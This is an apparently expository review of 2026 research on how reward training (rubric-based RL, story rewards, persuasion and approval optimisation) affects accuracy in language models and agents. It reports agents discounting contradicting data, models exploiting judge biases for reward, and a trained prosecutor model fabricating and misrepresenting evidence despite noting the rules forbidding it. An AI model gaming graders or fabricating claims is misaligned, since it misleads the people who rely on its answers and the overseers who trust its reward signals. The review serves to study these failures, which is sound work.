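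Sonnet may have been right to be suspicious. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure from textbooks that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and the reversed file is 50 times as likely if PAX7 marks them instead. The odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so PECAM1 is still the better answer. The question's wording also matters, because editing the file doesn't change which gene a published study *used*. But an accurate answer would at least report the conflict, and most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Agents didn't do much better when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, following changes in the proportions of cell types only 67% of the time.

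To find out how much prior knowledge mattered, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the question and the files. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. The same agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They evidently had the skill to read the data, and their prior knowledge of the genes had interfered with it. The test covers only ten questions, but both GPT models showed the same pattern.

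By default, graders didn't reward following the evidence. For each grader, Zhang and Li calculated the probability that a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half, so 0.5 would mean no preference. The benchmark's own scoring got 0.11, a low figure that was almost inevitable because it compares answers with the original key. LLM judges also had that key and weren't told about the edits, but they could read a condensed record of the agent's analysis. They still scored only 0.12 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.10 (GPT-5.6-Sol). When the researchers told them that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73. The judges could therefore use the evidence in the record, but without that instruction they graded agreement with the expected answer.

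### Working out what each cause predicts

Prior knowledge can't explain the failures in the simulated organisms, because Gogleva and colleagues invented all the names. To locate the problem, they took the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and gave all seven models the same records with different amounts of help.

Models did well when the comparison was explicit. Six of the seven models almost always picked the right fault when shown two possible faults, what each one predicts and a single decisive result. When the result contradicted a working hypothesis that the researchers had assigned them, they gave it up. They still chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when given a full record, typically 22 experiments, as long as the researchers supplied the predictions.

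Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had the same record and the same two faults but had to work out the predictions themselves. The weakest model did no better than guessing between the two faults, which would give about 50%.

The models could do the arithmetic in Bayes' rule but couldn't estimate the likelihoods it requires. An investigator who doesn't know how a refrigerator warms when its compressor fails can't tell that the log is surprising. The log then doesn't affect the conclusion, even though the investigator has read it and has no wish to dismiss it. Explaining away a result known to be awkward is a different fault, but both leave the investigator more confident in the main account than the evidence justifies.

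The models read too little into decisive results, but they also read too much into noise, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their errors. When two faults predicted nearly the same result and the experiment couldn't separate them, models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the observed result.

Agents that diagnosed correctly had usually pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down. Agents were right in 71% of the sessions where they did this, compared with 4% where they pushed it in only one direction. Comparing two opposite changes may make the evidence easier to interpret, or agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. The study can't separate these explanations.

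### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents lose track of what their results imply, one remedy is to make them write it down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a protocol that requires an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and for computed results it must also certify that the calculation was sound. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more and refuted only at 0.2 or less, and it doesn't allow anything in the record to be deleted.

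The agent, running on GPT-5.5 and answering questions about crystal structures, went through the full cycle of proposing, testing and updating. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison used only three runs of each agent, and the difference is partly due to their design, since only the first agent had a place to record a belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare how often the two agents were right.

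A record of the agent's probabilities makes it easier to notice when the agent discounts evidence. In one example, a hypothesis starts at 0.35 and a piece of evidence lowers it to 0.16. Converting both to odds shows that the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A reviewer can then judge whether 2.8 is reasonable, which is seldom possible with free-form reasoning.

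But the agent, not the protocol, chooses the new probability. An agent investigating the refrigerator could attach the log as evidence against the compressor, lower its belief from 80% to 67% and satisfy every rule, although the correct figure was 29%. Every hypothesis that began above 70% ended up supported, which suggests that the agent's freedom to choose might matter in practice. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have given high starting probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. They suggest adding an independent auditor to review the evidence and the updates.

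How well the protocol works also depends on the model using it. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Rival explanations

None of these agent studies shows that rewarding coherence causes discounting. The researchers tested finished models without training any, and didn't score the agents' answers for coherence or narrative quality. At least three other explanations fit the results.

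Prior knowledge is the best-supported explanation because of the gene-name test, but that test doesn't rule out a role for coherence. When the genes were named, textbook knowledge supplied the main account, and the reversed data conflicted with it. Hiding the names removed both the account and the conflict, so the test can't show why agents kept the account when they had one. They may have judged it more likely to be right than the data, or training may have made them prefer answers that leave nothing unresolved.

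Weak causal reasoning explains much of what happened in the simulated organisms. Supplying the missing predictions helped more than we would expect if the models had been sticking to a neat diagnosis. This argument has a gap, because the models reading those records hadn't developed their own diagnosis over a long session, so they had less to stick to.

The remaining possible explanation is that models are trained only on their final answers. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents will keep neglecting evidence until developers train the reasoning itself. Their results suggest that better scaffolds (the software that passes instructions and tool results to a model) won't fix the problem. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability.

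The argument is plausible, because a run that derives the right answer from the data earns the same grade as one that recalls it. On the BAISBench questions, recall alone would earn most of the reward. It could even be the better strategy on some of them, because a model would lose reward by following the evidence where the original data doesn't support the benchmark's answer. Zhang and Li had to drop four questions for this reason, from an initial 22 that a simple statistic could settle.

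This explanation could hold even if graders had no preference for neat stories. It remains untested, because nobody in these studies trained one copy of a model on final answers and another on its use of evidence, then tested both copies on the reversed files.

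## What happens when models are trained on written grading criteria

A developer who wants a model to use evidence, not just reach the expected answer, can include that in the written grading criteria. Training on written criteria is called rubric-based RL. It is the current practice closest to training on a writing-quality score, and developers use it for medical advice, research questions and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

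### A rubric for the refrigerator report

A person or a language model first writes a rubric for each prompt and gives every criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. For every answer that the model samples, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into one reward for the RL update. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

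$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer earns points for having a good property or for avoiding a fault, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

A small rubric for the clinic's report might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Tidy report | Full report |
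|---|---|---|---|
| Names the cause of the spoilage | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Describes at least three of the findings | 3 | Met | Met |
| Puts the events in order | 2 | Met | Met |
| States a fact that isn't in the file | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | | 10/10 | 7/10 |

No criterion rewards including evidence that conflicts with the main explanation, so the tidy report gets full marks without the temperature log. If the developer notices this and adds one with a weight of 2, the tidy report scores 10/12 and the full report 9/12, so training still favours the tidy one. The new criterion needs a weight above 3 for the full report to score higher, because the full report misses the 3 points for naming a cause.

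The judge can also mark a criterion wrongly. If the tidy report said that the inside "warmed around the time the compressor failed", a careless judge might accept this as what the log recorded. A more careful judge would correct that mark, but still couldn't mark a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Three training experiments

In three 2026 studies, researchers trained models on rubrics and compared the training score with a separate measure: one by Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*; and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Hao and colleagues. All three used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The table gives one medical run from each.

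| Study | Model | Training judge | Score under a rubric like the training one | Separate measure | Was factual accuracy measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts | Judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78% | Yes, rated by models: 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | Doubao-mini | Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 | Only by an exam: 65.2% to 62.6% |
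| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B, with a planted bias | Kept climbing | HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 | No, only overall quality |

Most of the criteria were for specific content. Style and communication made up only 11% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed. These results are therefore more about scores for coverage than scores for coherence or narrative quality.

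### Judges that mark wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training with two judges and compared each judge's marks with those of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), a panel that took no part in the training. The cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as passed and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A noisy judge would wrongly pass some criteria even if the model weren't learning to exploit it, so the share's rise is better evidence of exploitation than its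 level.

HealthBench provided a check from outside the experiment. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at a quarter of the gain, though it works out to about a fifth from the scores they list. The model trained with the better judge reached 0.316.

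The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false passes by type. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted something merely similar to what the criterion required. Crediting "around the time the compressor failed" as a report of the log would be an error of the last type. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

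It's usually hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting, so Wang and colleagues planted one at a time. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words, a blessing or a fixed format, and also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. In the self-praise run, the model's HealthBench score fell to 36.1. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised it from 42.8 to 47.4, so the fall came from the bonus, not from rubric training itself.

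The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers from the start, presumably because training reinforced the two together. If this holds more widely, a model would easily learn to exploit neat conclusions, since they often accompany competent work. However, six runs with one small model are weak evidence for that.

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training score never indicated when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that did, without using the panel. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. It stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the answers used to measure the gap also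 follow the rubric, so the signal wouldn't reveal a criterion missing from it.

### Rubrics that leave something out

Even with the better judge, the panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it compared them without the rubric. The same three models made the comparisons with and without the rubric, so bad marking can't be the main explanation. They rated the trained model higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56 out of 7) but much lower for conciseness (2.80 against 5.71).

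The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, had 90% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was correct had less than 4%. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

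The drop in factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 is the most direct evidence in these experiments that training on a quality score can lower accuracy, but part of it may come from the scale, which gives a 5 to an answer with one or two wrong claims and a 3 to an answer with three or four. An answer nearly three times as long will score worse even if the same share of its claims is wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt over the course of training, those that met more of the content criteria contained more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the correlation with the error *rate* was close to zero. So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims.

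Pooling all the prompts would have hidden even this, because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the damage to scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria. A model that misses the most important criterion can make up the points by meeting several easy ones. To measure this before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

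The trained model's behavior was consistent with those figures. When told "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The appropriateness score measures whether an answer gets the decision right for this user and states it clearly, so a buried recommendation can lower it as much as a wrong one. Rubric training did far less harm on tests with right answers. On a medical exam, the smaller model lost 2.6 points and a larger one, Qwen3-8B, lost almost nothing. On a graduate-level science exam, both models' scores rose. The training seems to have changed what the models put in their answers much more than it changed their knowledge.

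*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem closest to the missing criterion in the refrigerator example. It uses 169 tasks that press for a firm conclusion the evidence can't support. In 41 of them, credible sources contradict each other, and in 27, further evidence undercuts the apparent answer. For each task, a language model wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and failed a check against a list of rules about what the evidence allowed.

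One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, and its criterion on prevention gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation of why nobody could calculate the figure scored 36. The rubric required the mistake, which is worse than failing to check for it.

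Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main comparison. These rates depend heavily on which model checks the rules. On 45 harder tasks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Qin and colleagues didn't train any models on these rubrics. Their attacker could also read the criteria, whereas a model in RL normally has to find high-scoring answers by trial and error. The study shows that rubrics often reward unsupported conclusions, but it doesn't measure how often training would lead a model to write them.

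### Repairs

The obvious way to reduce grading errors is to use a better judge. Across the four runs Mahmoud and colleagues compared, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The better judge costs much more to run, and the trained models still did worse than the untrained one in both subjects.

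Using several judges has less support. The three-model panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 on a 100-point measure of agreement with medical experts' marks. GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 80.2, and even GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. A panel might still be harder to exploit, because an answer would have to fool every member, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on the panel's marks.

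For omissions, developers have to change the rubric. When Qin and colleagues told the rubric writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence, the failure rate on the 45 hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, though only Sonnet's change was clearly larger than chance. Across the three models, failures fell from 31 to 20 on tasks with too little evidence, but only from 27 to 23 on tasks where sources conflicted, as they do at the clinic. Rubrics that Qin and colleagues wrote to match the rules never failed on these tasks, so it is possible to write a good rubric for them.

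*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious flaw, another confirms the flaw, and a third rewrites the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is rewritten.

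The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the gain came from better criteria. Yang and colleagues then trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests and had GPT-4.1 compare their answers with a standard set, correcting for length. The smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, but only to 18.2% with the originals. For Qwen3-4B, the repair added less than a point (42.4% against 41.7%). These figures measure overall quality, not factual accuracy. The method also depends on the confirming model detecting the flaw. If that model rates a missing temperature log as unimportant, the rubric stays unchanged.

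*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions a method called Rubric Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random during training. This could stop a model from relying on a few easy criteria, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The tidy report meets the clinic's three original positive criteria and avoids the fault penalized by the fourth, so it would get full marks whichever of the four were left out.

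*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, which group the criteria into two to five stages of a task. An answer gets credit for a stage only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Qwen3-4B trained with these rubrics scored 36.8 for appropriateness instead of 26.0, and its coverage also improved slightly. Before this training, the model had scored 54.1, so the new rubrics recovered less than half of the loss.

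The researchers tested which part of the change mattered. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9, and having the judge give one score for the whole list gave 36.7. Allowing partial credit within a stage did about as well as all-or-nothing marking. The change helped because no criterion earned points on its own. Cutting the answers by 42% gave only 27.1, so length wasn't the main problem. A penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning.

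In the clinic example, suppose the developer groups "names the cause" with the added criterion about conflicting evidence, so that a report must meet both to get credit for either. The tidy report fails the group because it omits the log, and the full report fails because it doesn't name a cause. Both now score 7/12, which removes the tidy report's lead. The full report scores higher only if the developer also rewrites the first criterion to accept "the cause is unclear".

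### Rewards for good stories

Rubric training has a better record on writing tasks, including creative ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric-based RL raised Qwen3-4B from 49.2 to 64.6 on a general writing benchmark and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative one. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. Appropriateness rose by 16 points, although the same method lowered it by 29 points in medicine. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the models may work new material into the writing rather than tack it on. Extra detail may also be less risky when there are fewer facts to get wrong.

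Training for stories alone often starts with a reward model that predicts which stories readers will prefer. *StoryAlign* describes one trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. For about 30,000 of the pairs, a language model made a human-written story worse by rewriting part of it, for instance by changing only the ending so that the plot no longer made sense. The best version of the reward model picked the preferred story out of four 75% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, the best existing judge. When the preference depended mainly on coherence, it was right 77.5% of the time. The researchers used it for best-of-n selection rather than RL, and it generally chose stories closer to human preferences than other reward models did.

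Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use real books in place of a judge. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far and a brief synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a second, fixed model predict the chapter that the author actually wrote:

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right)$$

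Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, so a useful plan lowers the perplexity of the author's next chapter. A drop from 20 to 19.7 gives $I = 1.5$, which earns a reward of 0.9 out of 1. Gurung and Lapata trained on about 1,000 chapters, and people preferred the resulting chapters to those from untrained and conventionally trained models on almost every measure. The reward checks the plan against something outside it, the author's chapter, so a smooth plan that makes the prediction worse earns little or nothing. But that chapter is only one of many that could have followed, not a record of fact.

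These results, along with the screenwriters' preference for RL-trained stories, show that such rewards can improve prose in the judgment of readers and judges. They don't show how the rewards affect accuracy, because the tasks ask the model to invent. A story reward model works as intended when it learns to mark down endings with unexplained events. In the clinic's report, however, the correct ending may leave a temperature log unexplained. None of the story experiments tested whether the trained model would keep such a detail when writing from a factual file.

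## What happens when models are trained to persuade or win approval

Experiments on persuasion and approval can measure accuracy, unlike the story experiments, because their models write about real policies, court cases, products and documents. Persuasiveness is how far a text moves a reader's belief towards a chosen position. Approval is a reader's judgement that a text is correct, or better than an alternative. Both depend on how a reader reacts, as narrative quality does, and an account that gives one clear explanation and leaves no questions open may well score higher on all three.

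Training for persuasion or approval also differs from training for coherence or narrative quality. Someone who sets out to persuade has picked the conclusion before looking at the evidence, whereas a storyteller has no side to defend. If the clinic wanted its insurer to pay for a new compressor, for example, leaving out the temperature log would help its case. The effect of training for approval depends on what readers are asked to judge. Readers asked whether an answer is correct are at least trying to judge accuracy, while those asked to pick the better sales pitch are not. Readers may also approve of a warm manner, which has more to do with sycophancy than with narrative quality.

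### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Across three studies with 76,977 UK adults, most participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them to take one side. They rated their agreement before and after. The persuasive effect is how much further their opinions moved than a control group's, in points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and the researchers counted those scoring above 50 out of 100 as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

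The researchers tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. One method, best-of-n sampling, used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. The other method trained the language model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study.

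| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Imitation may have raised accuracy because many of the copied conversations came from GPT-4o, which had been through far more post-training than the Llama models. Picking the reply most likely to persuade made the models less accurate, while learning from persuasive text did not.

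The loss of 2.22 points looks small, but it came from weak selection pressure, since best-of-12 moves each reply only about 1.6 nats from the original model. In the medical rubric experiment, longer answers contained more mistakes but the error rate hardly changed. Here, the models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and a larger share of their claims were wrong.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

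A model trained to persuade might become less accurate because false claims persuade people, or because whatever else makes it persuasive also produces false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive (the estimate was a fall of 0.73 points, within the range of chance). Across all the conditions, persuasiveness also had no positive association with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

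The fabrication test is weak because the instruction added only 2.5 points of inaccuracy, too little to show much effect on persuasion either way. The second result is better evidence, though it's a correlation.

Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was the most persuasive, scoring 2.29 points higher than a plain "be as persuasive as you can." The second-best prompt scored 1.37 points higher than the plain one, so the storytelling prompt, which was among the other seven, trailed the facts prompt by at least 0.9 points.

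The fact-heavy prompt also lowered accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that prompt, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to at least nine false claims per conversation with the fact-heavy prompt, compared with about two with the others. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of true ones that support its side, but the study didn't test this.

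These results are harder to apply to narrative quality because readers didn't find stories the most convincing. Training for persuasion pushed the models to pack in facts, and the errors came with the facts. A model trained to write a neat report might instead make fewer claims and be less accurate because of what it left out. The fact-checking wouldn't have caught those omissions, because it rated only the claims the models made.

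Accuracy also fell between two of OpenAI's own releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI post-trained the two versions differently, and outsiders can't inspect how, so they can't tell whether the same change caused both differences.

It's also unsettled which training methods make a model persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse of the Llama result. Among 835 participants, a model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the same model without that training. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments had no measurable additional effect. Participants read fixed texts rather than conversing, and the preference method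 changed the model itself instead of selecting among its replies. The experiment measured attitude change, so it doesn't show how the training affected accuracy.

### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

In a conversation about politics, a model can cite any fact, which makes an obscure truth hard to tell from an invention. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by using court cases with a fixed list of evidence. They used 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and received the evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror who saw only what the prosecutor chose to present. After each of three rounds, the juror stated a probability that the defendant was guilty.

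The researchers trained the prosecutor with RL on this reward:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. The list of evidence doesn't appear in the reward.

A "stubborn" juror started out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised that by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96% on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor had instructions in its prompt to be honest about what it presented.

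In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list of evidence, and surveillance cameras did not exist in the Victorian or Edwardian era. The prosecutor also claimed that only one of the men could enter the room where the bag had been, although according to the evidence, the key was on the outside of the door.

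Wei and colleagues count that last claim separately, as misrepresentation, because it distorts a real item of evidence. Their definition includes presenting a hedged item as a definite finding. In the refrigerator report, changing "may already have been failing" to "was already failing" would count. Misrepresentation was among the tactics that increased most during training. They didn't count omission as a fault because the juror's instructions included a warning that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence.

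The same instructions explain much of the fabrication. They told the juror that the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", and told the stubborn version to demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". The stubborn juror therefore required more proof than many cases contained, but had no reason to doubt any proof it got. By the end of training, 73% of games with a neutral juror, who started at 50%, contained a fabrication, as did nearly all games with the stubborn one.

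This probably also explains why Wei and colleagues linked false claims to persuasion more directly than the political study had. After adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model across 8,800 games, they found that fabrication, misrepresentation and logical appeals were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in belief. Unlike a juror instructed to believe everything, people can doubt what they read, so the jump from one to six is a poor guide to how much a model would invent for human readers. It better shows what happens when the grader accepts whatever the text asserts.

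The models trained in the courtroom setting also fabricated much more when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, though their training included neither role. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabricated claims more than doubled.

### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

A model that states a false claim may be able to tell that it is false, or may mistake it for part of the evidence. To distinguish these cases, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training. They showed each model its claims along with the list of evidence and asked whether each claim was true. In one version they asked directly. In the other they first replayed the trial to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer.

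Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones, presumably because they were cruder. But the models got worse at recognising any given set as training went on. They also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked outside it. The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication happens because the models fail to notice that a claim has no support, not because they are being deliberately deceptive.

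Every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would produce the same pattern. A mix of true and false claims would have shown whether the model got worse at telling them apart.

### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several safeguards and counted how many of 11 forbidden tactics the prosecutor used in each game. Four of the tactics distort the facts, and the other seven pressure the juror, for instance by dictating what to believe. "Demonstrations" in the table are 614 example arguments, free of forbidden tactics, that the model trained on before RL.

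| Safeguard | When measured | Reduction, Qwen3-4B | Reduction, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt listing allowed and forbidden tactics | Before RL | 6% | 14% |
| The same prompt, plus the model's own demonstrations | Before RL | 19% | 27% |
| The same prompt, plus demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | Before RL | 45% | 16% |
| The same prompt, plus a penalty for each forbidden tactic | After 200 steps of RL | 57% | 55% |
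| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | 72% | 61% |

The prompt and the demonstrations helped at first, but the models soon went back to the forbidden tactics when the reward still depended only on how much the juror's belief changed. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change which arguments earn the most reward. In some games, the model wrote in its reasoning which tactics the rules forbade, then used them in its argument.

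The penalty does change that. It subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic that an auditing model found, and the auditor, unlike the juror, had the full list of evidence. But persuasiveness improved less. With the prompt and the penalty, training improved the average change in the juror's belief by about a quarter, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger with a plainer prompt and no penalty. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations recovered part of the lost gain for Qwen3-8B, raising its improvement from 26% to 48.5%.

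The percentages in the table somewhat overstate the improvement in accuracy, because most of the reduction came from tactics that pressured the juror. Tactics that distort facts were harder to remove.

Training the models to detect fabrications was the most surprising failure. They became almost perfect at detection but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. Training with the penalty reduced forbidden tactics but didn't clearly improve detection. Being able to recognise a false claim evidently doesn't stop a model from making one if the claim still earns reward.

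The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both juror and auditor. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

### Customers, voters and followers

Market competition can push models in the same direction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personas, who picked the version they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o compared the finished texts with the original product description, biography or article and flagged any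 that were false or misleading.

The table gives results for the variant with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Texts flagged before | Texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
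| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. This is a real deterioration, but most posts still contained no disinformation by this measure. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's summary come from different ways of training Llama, the first without readers' comments and the second with them. Without the comments, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

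Some of the false details are small and make the text more precise than its source, which is hard for a reader to notice. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description named no material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article had said at least 78.

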